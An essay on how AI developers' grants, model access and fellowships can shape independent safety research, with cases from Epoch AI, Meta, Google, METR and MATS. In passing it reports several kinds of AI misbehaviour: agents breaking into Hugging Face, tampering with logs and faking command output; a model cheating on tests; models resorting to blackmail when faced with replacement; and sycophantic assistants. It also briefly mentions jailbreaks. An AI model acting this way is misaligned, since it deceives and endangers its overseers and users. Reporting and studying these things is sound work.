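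OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. One contributor thought that a written promise would hardly be more reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could repeatedly test small experimental models on them to see which changes helped, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. The 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back would have allowed a fair check of o3's score, but the set was not ready when OpenAI announced the score.

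Epoch AI does seem to have been free to publish scores. In April 2025, within days of o3's public release, it reported that the released version solved about 10% of the problems. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power for the earlier result, or a different set of problems. The result was still awkward for OpenAI, which had paid for the test.

Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Keeping the problems secret meant that far fewer mathematicians could look for mistakes, but it was reasonable, since companies could otherwise have trained on the answers. Keeping the donor secret had no such benefit. Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in future, and *Our funding* now lists its donors with dates and sums.

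### Meta and the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, and a group of academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. The academics got much better terms on publication than Epoch AI had. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explained in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and controlled the text, and that Meta could not block any results. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. The team registered its analysis plans before the data were available and released them with the papers.

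Nyhan and colleagues described an experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For three months around the election, Meta showed some of them about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of their attitudes, including hostility towards the other side.

As an unusual safeguard, the project also had an independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He observed 350 online meetings, read emails and drafts, and carried out 41 interviews. He concluded in the journal *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because it was "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

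Most of Wagner's reasons concerned access to data and control over the research, not the right to publish. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, because they would have had to become temporary Meta employees to get it. They checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Meta could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics switch off or alter existing features, for example by showing posts in chronological order, but not design new ones to test.

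One team asked Meta for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and understood that it could not have any. After Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else was available.

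Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments, and told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects. There were good scientific reasons for that order, since experiments are easier to analyse and they appeal to leading journals. Wagner thought the evidence fitted either those reasons or a preference for publishing small effects first. As a result of the order, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Another paper, on the whole flow of information on Facebook, had to wait, although its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it to get tenure.

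In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the academics had signed the contract on Social Science One's website, like other researchers who used its data. That contract gave Meta at least 30 days to check drafts for confidential information. The first four of 16 or 17 planned papers did not appear until July 2023, almost three years after the 2020 election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another as a working paper in May 2025. Wagner thought the delay had made the findings less likely to change the platforms before the 2024 election.

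The academics had also tried to keep Meta from using the results early. Originally, Meta's executives would see the findings only a few weeks before publication, and in return the academics could not present them at conferences. As the work dragged on, both sides relaxed these rules. Lead authors could present results after Meta checked their slides for privacy problems, and Meta's researchers could then share those results inside the company.

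Meta could still promote the findings as it chose. In the same statement, Clegg wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal Science both objected that this overstated the findings. The academic leaders had stopped Meta from releasing the statement before the papers came out, but they had no power over its contents.

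It later emerged that Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that reviewers and editors did not know about the effect of these measures when they assessed one of the papers. They compare the measures to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the study's researchers acknowledged that the changes could have affected their results. Meta may have taken the measures to limit harm during a tense election. Even so, the academics' control over the text could not protect them from Meta changing what they were measuring.

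A developer that supplies the data for a study of its chatbot's users could keep a promise never to block a paper and still complicate the study by changing the chatbot's safeguards halfway through. A clause requiring the developer to report such changes would be as useful to the researchers as a right to publish.

### Google's review of its own scientists

Academics who write papers with company scientists can be subject to the company's rules without signing anything, because their co-authors usually need permission to publish. In December 2020, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation.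 A senior manager used the headline's phrase in comments on a paper about content recommendation systems. Reuters found at least three cases where Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light.

One of the papers that Reuters described showed that language models can reproduce private and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that a draft had warned that this might breach copyright or European privacy law, and that the authors removed the passage after Google's review. If the source was right, Google's reviewers changed what co-authors at Stanford, Berkeley and Northeastern University published under their own names, although the main finding stayed in the paper.

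That month Google also parted with Timnit Gebru, who helped to lead its research on AI ethics, in a dispute over another paper on the risks of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on reducing those risks. The paper appeared in March 2021. Gebru's co-authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, which did not object to the paper.

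Academic co-authors can make a paper harder to suppress, because a company can order its own staff to withdraw their names but can't give orders to a university. However, if the staff withdraw, the academics lose colleagues who may have done much of the work, and possibly the right to use the company's data, so many would rather cut a paragraph the company objects to. The cases date from 2020, and Google may have changed its procedures since then. But technology companies generally require their scientists to get approval before publishing, so the problem isn't limited to Google.

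### How common the clauses are, and what they do

Nobody seems to have collected the contracts that AI developers sign with outside researchers, so nobody can say how many let the donor delay or block publication. The evidence is better in medicine. For *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), Mello, Clarridge and Studdert asked officials at 122 American medical schools who negotiate clinical-trial contracts which clauses they would accept. Officials at 107 of the schools took part.

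More than 85% of schools would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish the results, so by 2005 most schools would probably have refused the clause that Dong signed. Schools agreed much less about subtler clauses.

| Clause giving the sponsor the right to | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first draft of the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
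| Stop researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Add its own statistical analyses to the paper | 24% | 47% | 29% |

Disputes after signing were also common. In the previous year, 30% of the officials had dealt with at least one dispute over intellectual property, 17% with at least one over control of data or access to it, and 75% with at least one over payment.

These were survey answers, and officials may describe their standards as stricter than they are in practice. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) instead compared the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 industry trials approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995 with the published papers. Forty of the protocols (91%) described limits on the researchers' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the sponsor owned the data, had to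 approve the manuscript, or both.

None of the 44 papers mentioned these limits. The protocols come from another country and predate the American survey by about a decade, so the two studies do not show that medical schools were breaking their own rules. But readers of the Danish trials had no way to tell which papers had needed a company's approval. Likewise, the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI. Gøtzsche and colleagues could find out only because an ethics committee had kept the protocols. Often no such file exists for an AI safety grant. An independent researcher who tests a chatbot without human participants may never have to show her plans to anyone but the donor.

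Contracts can also affect a field when researchers move from public to private money. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) links grants at 22 American universities to researchers' later papers, patents and careers. It studies people whose narrow field suddenly lost much of its federal funding for reasons unrelated to their own work. These researchers published fewer papers, especially basic and higher-quality ones, and founded fewer high-tech companies. They obtained more patents, but these were cited less often and more often belonged to private firms.

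Private funding rose and replaced part of the lost public money. Babina and colleagues used contracts between universities and companies to explain the change in output. Companies were more likely than the government to claim rights over the results. A loss of public money can therefore make research less open even if the same people stay in the same laboratories and no company blocks a paper.

The effect in AI safety would probably look different. Safety researchers seldom produce anything worth patenting, and developers' grants often come with an expectation that the results will be public. Developers have more to gain from owning test questions, collections of dangerous prompts and records of how models fail, which they can use to improve their next model. To find out whether private money was making the field less open, a researcher would have to count the datasets that outsiders cannot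 see, and the FrontierMath case suggests that she might not know whom to ask for them.

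## The prospect of renewed funding and continued access

A researcher whose contract lets her publish whatever she likes may still hope for a second grant from the same donor. If she drops a criticism to protect her chances, the donor has influenced her work, even though nobody at the company asked for the change or knows about it. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access to its models can face the same pressure without taking any money.

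### Threats, patterns and anticipation

Someone at the company might tell a researcher that she will not get the next grant if she publishes a critical paper. Such a threat is the easiest kind of pressure to prove because it can leave evidence, such as an email or a witness. It is probably also rare, since a donor has little to gain from making the threat explicit.

If researchers know that a donor has dropped critics before, the donor can get the same result without a threat. Any cardiologist who heard how drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts would have understood the risk. An investigator could look for such a pattern in the donor's renewal decisions, but would need a lot of them. Suppose a donor renews half of its ordinary grants but only 30% of those held by critics. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the investigator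 would need roughly 90 critics and as many other grantees. The Alignment Project, one of the larger funds, made only 60 awards in its first batch. If only five of the donor's grantees were critics, there would be about a 16% chance that at least three of them won renewal, even at the 30% rate. A few well-known critics who kept their funding therefore can't prove that a donor is fair.

A researcher may also expect a donor to penalize criticism even if it has never threatened or punished anyone. She may be wrong, but she will never find out if she leaves the criticism out of her paper, and the donor can truthfully deny having pressured her. The only evidence would be in her early drafts, her messages to co-authors or her answers to an anonymous survey. Even the drafts would be ambiguous, because authors cut paragraphs for many reasons.

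A rule against retaliation would deal with threats, and might gradually undo a donor's bad reputation. It would do less about researchers' anticipation of retaliation, because they would have to believe the rule before it changed what they wrote. A donor could make the rule more believable by paying the whole grant at the start or letting outsiders decide on renewals.

### What a critical paper costs

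Suppose a researcher has a $150,000 grant and a 50% chance of renewing it for the same amount. She thinks publishing a paper that criticises the donor would lower that chance to 30%. Publishing would then reduce her expected renewal funding by $30,000, from $75,000 to $45,000.

The expected cost falls if she can apply elsewhere. Suppose each other funder has a 25% chance of offering her an equal grant, decides independently and doesn't take the paper into account. She needs only one grant, so the donor's reaction matters only if every other funder turns her down. With *n* other funders, the paper's expected cost to her is $30,000 × 0.75ⁿ.

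| Other funders | Chance of a grant without the paper | Chance of a grant with the paper | Expected cost of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | $30,000 |
| 1 | 63% | 48% | $22,500 |
| 2 | 72% | 61% | about $16,900 |
| 4 | 84% | 78% | about $9,500 |

Alternative funders protect her much less if they share the donor's dislike of critics. If she has two such funders and the paper lowers each one's chance of funding her from 25% to 15%, the paper costs her about $33,700, more than if she had no alternatives. This could happen in AI safety, where several developers pay into the same funds. If the two funders instead prefer independent critics, and the paper raises each one's chance of funding her to 35%, it costs her only about $2,200.

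The example leaves out other possible losses and gains. The grant pays for students and computing as well as the researcher's own time, so she may be risking a student's job over a paragraph that only she cares about. But a striking critical result can make her reputation and attract other offers. Few researchers would calculate all this, and most would go by a vague sense that a paper might annoy someone. Her estimate of the donor's reaction affects what she writes, even though it can be badly wrong.

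### The terms of the Fast Grants

Routine grant administration can create this pressure. In the published terms of its Fast Grants, OpenAI wrote that it might pay some multi-year grants annually, "after a lightweight review of progress", but it did not specify who would carry out the review or what would count as progress. Such a check is reasonable because it helps a funder avoid paying a team that has stopped working, and the word "lightweight" suggests that most teams would pass.

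Even so, a slightly lower chance of passing can cost a team a lot of money. Suppose a team wins $2 million, the programme's maximum, in four yearly payments of $500,000, and gets nothing more if it fails a review. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of the three reviews, its expected funding after the first payment is about $1.35 million. If a critical paper in the first year lowers that chance to 90% for each review, the expected funding falls to about $1.22 million, a loss of about $135,000.

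Graduate students on the $150,000 fellowship had more to lose personally, because half of it was their stipend and only the other half was for computing and research. OpenAI hoped to continue the one-year programme "if this goes well". The phrase seems to refer to the programme as a whole, but a student could easily read it as a comment on her own performance. OpenAI also hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it. This would give them more freedom, but they would also deal with the donor alone.

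OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Any grantee who had avoided upsetting that team now needed the goodwill of other people. OpenAI had only expressed a hope of continuing the fellowship, so it could let the awards run out without breaking a promise. It kept funding outside safety research, but through newer programmes such as the Alignment Project and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which chose their own recipients.

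The team's collapse had nothing to do with what the grantees had found, so it could be used to test whether the prospect of renewed funding had influenced them. If they had been holding back, they might have become more critical of OpenAI once renewal looked unlikely. But the resignations also gave everyone in the field a new reason to criticise the company, and an investigator would need to know which grantees had expected further funding.

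### New America, Munich and Toronto

The best-known dispute of this kind in the technology industry concerns New America, a think tank in Washington. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who led New America's Open Markets team, published a statement praising the fine and urging American regulators to act. That August, Kenneth Vogel reported in The New York Times that New America had told the team to leave. Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million since 1999. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company and had chaired New America's board until 2016. Lynn said Schmidt had complained about the statement to Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president.

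Slaughter denied that Lynn's views were the reason and blamed his behaviour towards colleagues. Google denied having any part in the decision. Both denials could be true and the money could still have influenced the decision. The Times also reported on an earlier email in which Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to think about the funding he was putting at risk for others. She could have had that worry without any threat from Google. Worries like this rarely leave evidence, and the email exists only because the person worried about the money was not the person writing the criticism. It doesn't prove that she removed the team for that reason a year later.

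In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years to a new institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German newspaper, reported that December that the money would come in yearly instalments and that Facebook could stop paying. The university said Facebook had no influence over the institute's research. As with the Fast Grants, a right to stop paying is not evidence that the donor used it, or that anyone at the institute changed a paper because of it. But an institute that gets most of its budget from one company has far more to lose than a professor with several grants, because without that money it might have to lay off staff or close.

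Imperial Tobacco, by contrast, did withdraw its money from the University of Toronto, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The company had regularly supported an annual conference at the university's law faculty, but stopped after the faculty's students helped to bring about criminal charges against Shoppers Drug Mart, a pharmacy chain, for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla call this retribution. They rely on an earlier account and include no response from the company, so its motive is less certain than the withdrawal. Imperial Tobacco did have a reason to be annoyed, because its owner, Imasco, also owned the pharmacies.

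The trouble the students caused cost other people their funding. When a donor punishes a whole institution, colleagues and administrators have a reason to discourage critics, as Slaughter's email did at New America. Abdalla and Abdalla also report that Robert Prichard, a former law dean who became the university's president, was a director of Imasco, though they don't claim that he took part in the decision about the conference.

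### Access without payment

A developer can also give researchers access to its unreleased models, which no other donor can supply. An evaluator who loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models, for example, cannot replace it, however much money she has. She would be in the first row of the table in the worked example.

METR, the non-profit whose GPT-5 report needed OpenAI's approval, is a good example because it has tried to avoid depending on developers' money. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from the employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", which give it free use of companies' models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, apparently an earlier post, METR's founder, Barnes, described a looser rule under which some employees could donate. She wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives"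 and named free access to models as one of them.

In August 2026 the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI covered the cost of the tokens, which the investigators valued at about $400,000, as a commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out. The tokens were used to analyse OpenAI's own incident, so they did not enrich METR, but few small organisations could have bought them.

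METR also needed OpenAI's permission at every step. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and that the company then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning but excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. Almost all the data came from one week in July, although Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

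Another commenter argued that OpenAI could refuse future access or stop the free tokens if it disliked what METR wrote. That is true, but there is no sign that it threatened to. The full report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This helps readers judge how much OpenAI removed, but not whether the investigators softened their writing because they would need access again.

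In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement. Its staff get six weeks of access and no payment, OpenAI covers the cost of computing, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates the second. METR is in a similar position. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes a second, broader METR assessment subject to "mutual agreement" on its scope.

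Critics complained that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". This expectation may well be sincere, but the prospect of a deeper relationship also gives every assessor a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

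Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the pilot quietly. They would help less if OpenAI never agreed to the follow-up, since it could give many plausible reasons for declining.

Evaluators also rely on the company's employees to tell them what to look for. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees stay silent, evaluators can miss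 problems even when they are willing to criticise the company.

Paid evaluators can lose money and access. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards. It says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license evaluators, partly to stop them from approving everything to keep clients. Licensing would let a regulator punish lenient evaluators, but developers might still choose the most lenient one if they could choose among licensed evaluators.

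### Critics who kept their access or funding

METR's record is the best evidence that criticizing an AI company need not end an evaluator's relationship with it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. METR's August investigation described agents tampering with logs and faking the output of commands. Less than three months later, OpenAI gave METR access again. METR also reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents in March 2026, and has since published an October assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

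METR's terms with developers have also improved over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement, warned readers not to regard METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR had done that work under non-disclosure agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation or the right to tell outsiders what it found. If developers had been punishing METR for criticism, its access should have shrunk as its findings became more embarrassing.

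However, OpenAI had other reasons to invite METR back. The company said the new assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports that California was suing OpenAI over loss of control of its models. Leaving out METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would have looked bad. METR was also unusually secure, with about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months. A little-known group with tokens from one developer and no other supporters might have fared worse, and few people would notice if it lost access. OpenAI also acknowledged that the first assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

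There is less evidence about funding. SecureBio reported in April 2025 that an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on virus questions that SecureBio had written with money from the AI Safety Fund. The result was alarming and concerned a donor's product, and the fund still announced a second grant to SecureBio that December. But a finding that a model is too capable does much less damage to a company than evidence that the company broke its own safety rules or ignored harm to its users. A better test would be a case in which a researcher used a developer's grant to publish evidence of that kind and then applied to the same developer for another grant.

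## Fellowships in which company staff mentor young researchers

A fellow often has much closer contact with a developer than a grantee does. A team with one of OpenAI's Fast Grants had to send the company a short email every quarter, but a fellow may talk to her mentor at a company every week, at a point in her career when one reference can decide whether she gets a job. The mentor can influence her even if the company isn't paying her. Developers give almost no money to MATS, for example, but their staff choose and train some of its fellows. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, calls MATS the largest AI safety research fellowship.

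### From application to paper

OpenAI closed applications for its Safety Fellowship on 3 May 2026 and promised decisions by 25 July. It welcomed social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists, and put research ability ahead of formal credentials. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, but the company expects each of them to produce a substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the programme on 5 February 2027. Applicants had to send questions to an address at Constellation, so the centre probably helped to run the process. OpenAI did not announce how many fellows it would take, who would mentor them or who would propose the projects.

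The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, that February. It almost certainly designed the five-month programme before the report appeared, though it could have chosen when to announce it. The loss of the teams also mattered to applicants for a more practical reason, since they needed experienced people at OpenAI to teach them.

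Anthropic has published more about its process. It set a deadline of 18 October for the cohort starting in January 2027. Fellows need no PhD or earlier papers, but they need strong Python programming and an interest in Anthropic's mission, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with outside tools, such as open-source models and public APIs, and to aim for a public result. The programme has grown beyond safety. Two of its five tracks cover AI safety and security, and the others cover the performance of machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding them), and economics and policy.

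MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its next cohort runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical projects, about as much as Anthropic does. Its stipend of $1,600 a week is less than half of Anthropic's, but MATS also pays for housing and most meals. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from independent groups such as Redwood Research. They lead "streams", each organised around a mentor's research agenda.

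About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a language model to reject the weakest applicants and score the rest, and the mentors in each stream then ranked their applicants. For 2027, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. So an OpenAI employee who mentors a stream helps choose its fellows, even though OpenAI doesn't pay them.

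Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, submit a research plan halfway through, and present their results at a symposium. They can then apply for another six or twelve months of funding, which requires the mentor's endorsement.

| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mostly Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures |
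| Who picks the fellows | OpenAI, probably with Constellation's help | Anthropic | MATS screens applicants, then mentors rank them |
| Who proposes the project | Not announced | Mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose | Fellow and mentor, within the mentor's agenda |
| Who owns and clears the paper | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The donors in the last column of the table gave almost all of MATS's money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash for 2025, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have given credits and subscriptions worth an estimated $255,000 since late 2024. Coefficient Giving supplies mentors too. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows in Coefficient Giving's stream may draft part of a future call for proposals,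 so the main philanthropic donor also trains young people in its own way of thinking.

None of the three organisations explains in its call who owns a fellow's paper or who must approve it. A fellow who uses only public models has seen little that a company needs to keep secret, so a developer would have weak grounds for a long review. But if her mentor is a co-author, the mentor will probably need the employer's permission to publish, as Google's scientists did in 2020. A company that has no contract with a MATS fellow could therefore delay her paper.

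### The choice of project

Anthropic says the fellows work on some of its highest-priority questions, and it has used some of their results. One fellow found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic calls this a key component of the stricter safeguards it applies to its more dangerous models. In a project less flattering to developers, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated offices where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail. Fellows also work on model organisms, the deliberately dangerous systems that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid.

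This list doesn't show whether mentors changed what the fellows studied, because many fellows may have applied to do exactly this work. Anthropic could find out by asking applicants which project they would most like to do, then comparing their answers with the projects they did after hearing the pitches. An outsider could learn more from MATS, where people apply to company and independent mentors at the same time. They could compare pairs of applicants who listed the same streams and got similar rankings, but where one went to Google DeepMind's stream and the other to Redwood Research's. With enough such pairs, any consistent difference in the fellows' later topics would probably come from the mentors.

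MATS staff choose the mentors, who then choose the fellows, and the number of places depends partly on how much funders like the mentors. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had about 60 fellows in a field that it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it warned that backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field. That winter 52% of the fellows' presentations were about interpretability, and MATS decided to reduce the subject's share and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. Some of that winter's mentors worked for AI developers, but MATS had chosen them, so the imbalance is evidence of MATS's influence more than of any company's.

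### Daily judgement of good work

After a project starts, the mentor influences it through many small decisions, such as whether a result is strong enough to report, which objection needs another experiment, and how bluntly to describe a failure. MATS calls this kind of judgement "taste", one of the three things it tries to develop in fellows.

Fellows value this influence highly. One told MATS that "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" was the most valuable part of the programme. Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022, says in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that he arrived without his own view of which parts of alignment mattered and left with a much deeper one. Neither of his mentors worked for a developer, and he later founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Good teachers influence beginners in this way, and beginners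 usually want them to.

Mentoring by company staff matters to donor influence only if company mentors judge work differently from other mentors, and they might. For example, a researcher at a developer may sincerely prefer a safety test that her company can run in the week before a release to one that takes six months, because she has seen slow tests ignored. Her fellow would then learn, as a rule of good research, that useful tests are quick. Neither of them would think of this rule as serving the company's interest, and it would not be a foolish one, but harms that take months to appear, such as dependence on a chatbot, would get less attention.

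MATS could test for this by asking fellows to rate the same 20 research proposals in their first week, their last week and a year later, and asking the mentors and some rejected applicants to do the same. If the fellows' ratings moved towards their mentors' and the rejected applicants' did not, the mentoring would have had an effect. Some movement would be welcome, because novices should learn from experts. A difference between fellows with company mentors and fellows with independent ones would be more informative if it appeared on proposals that touch a developer's interests, such as a study of whether a company kept its safety promises.

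### Co-authors and references

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. The strongest signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing about her from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. One complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", but MATS found that a careful assessment from a known safety researcher was very persuasive.

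A mentor's good opinion matters a great deal even to a fellow who never wants to work for the mentor's company. In a 2025 MATS survey, 21 alumni said a reference from their mentor had helped their careers. A fellow who disagrees with her mentor about how harshly to describe the company's model would risk losing this reference and the endorsement she needs for more funding at MATS. The mentor may never hold the disagreement against her, but she would not know that in advance.

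Co-authorship with company staff has not prevented the publication of unflattering results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS features and whose 19 authors include Anthropic researchers, reports that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. Another paper that MATS features, from August 2026, describes a security flaw that let outsiders read the hidden reasoning of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The researchers recovered 182 passwords and similar credentials from records that developers had shared publicly without knowing what they contained. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes. Both papers criticise products, whose flaws companies can usually fix. Companies may be less tolerant of a fellow's paper about their own conduct.

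An investigator could look for an effect on tone by comparing how papers that test several companies' models describe each one. If fellows with Anthropic mentors described Anthropic's models more mildly than fellows with Google DeepMind mentors did, after allowing for differences in the results, that would be evidence of deference. It would not show who softened the wording, since the mentor may have edited the draft. Earlier drafts would show who did, if the authors kept them.

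### The prospect of a job

The fellowship also lets Anthropic evaluate potential employees, and it hires over 35% of fellows. In 2024, MATS mentors guessed that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from a developer's safety team within a year. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week "work trials" that would screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

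Criticizing a company's model might not hurt a fellow's chances of being hired. Safety teams need people who find problems, and a fellow who exposes a serious weakness in the model may impress them more than one who finds nothing. She has more reason to be careful about criticizing the company itself, and might keep quiet about a release she thought was rushed. Nobody seems to have collected evidence on whether fellows hold back in this way.

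Hiring freezes could help show whether the prospect of a job affects what fellows write about a company. MATS found that some large organisations could not hire all the people they had room to supervise, because of internal limits on staff numbers. If a developer imposed such a limit for reasons unrelated to its fellows, the next cohort would have less to gain from pleasing it. An investigator could compare what that cohort and the previous one wrote publicly about the company. However, the fellows would have to know about the limit, and a few dozen people might not write enough for the comparison to work.

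### What the published figures leave out

Most of the figures come from the organisations that run the programmes, which use them to attract applicants and donors.

| Programme | What the organiser reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No outcomes yet | Size of the cohort |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 200 fellows, over 65% published, over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | What happened to rejected applicants |
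| MATS | 631 participants since late 2021, over 220 papers, 75% of alumni in AI alignment, transparency and security | Share hired by developers, and what happened to rejected applicants |
| Astra, Constellation's own fellowship | Over 80% of the first cohort in full-time AI safety jobs | Share at each employer, and what happened to rejected applicants |

In the notice for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, but its later figure for published work is 65%. The two figures may not count the same thing, since a fellow can finish a paper without publishing it, and recent fellows may need more time. Anthropic could list the titles of the unpublished projects and the reasons they stopped, which could help readers judge the donor's influence.

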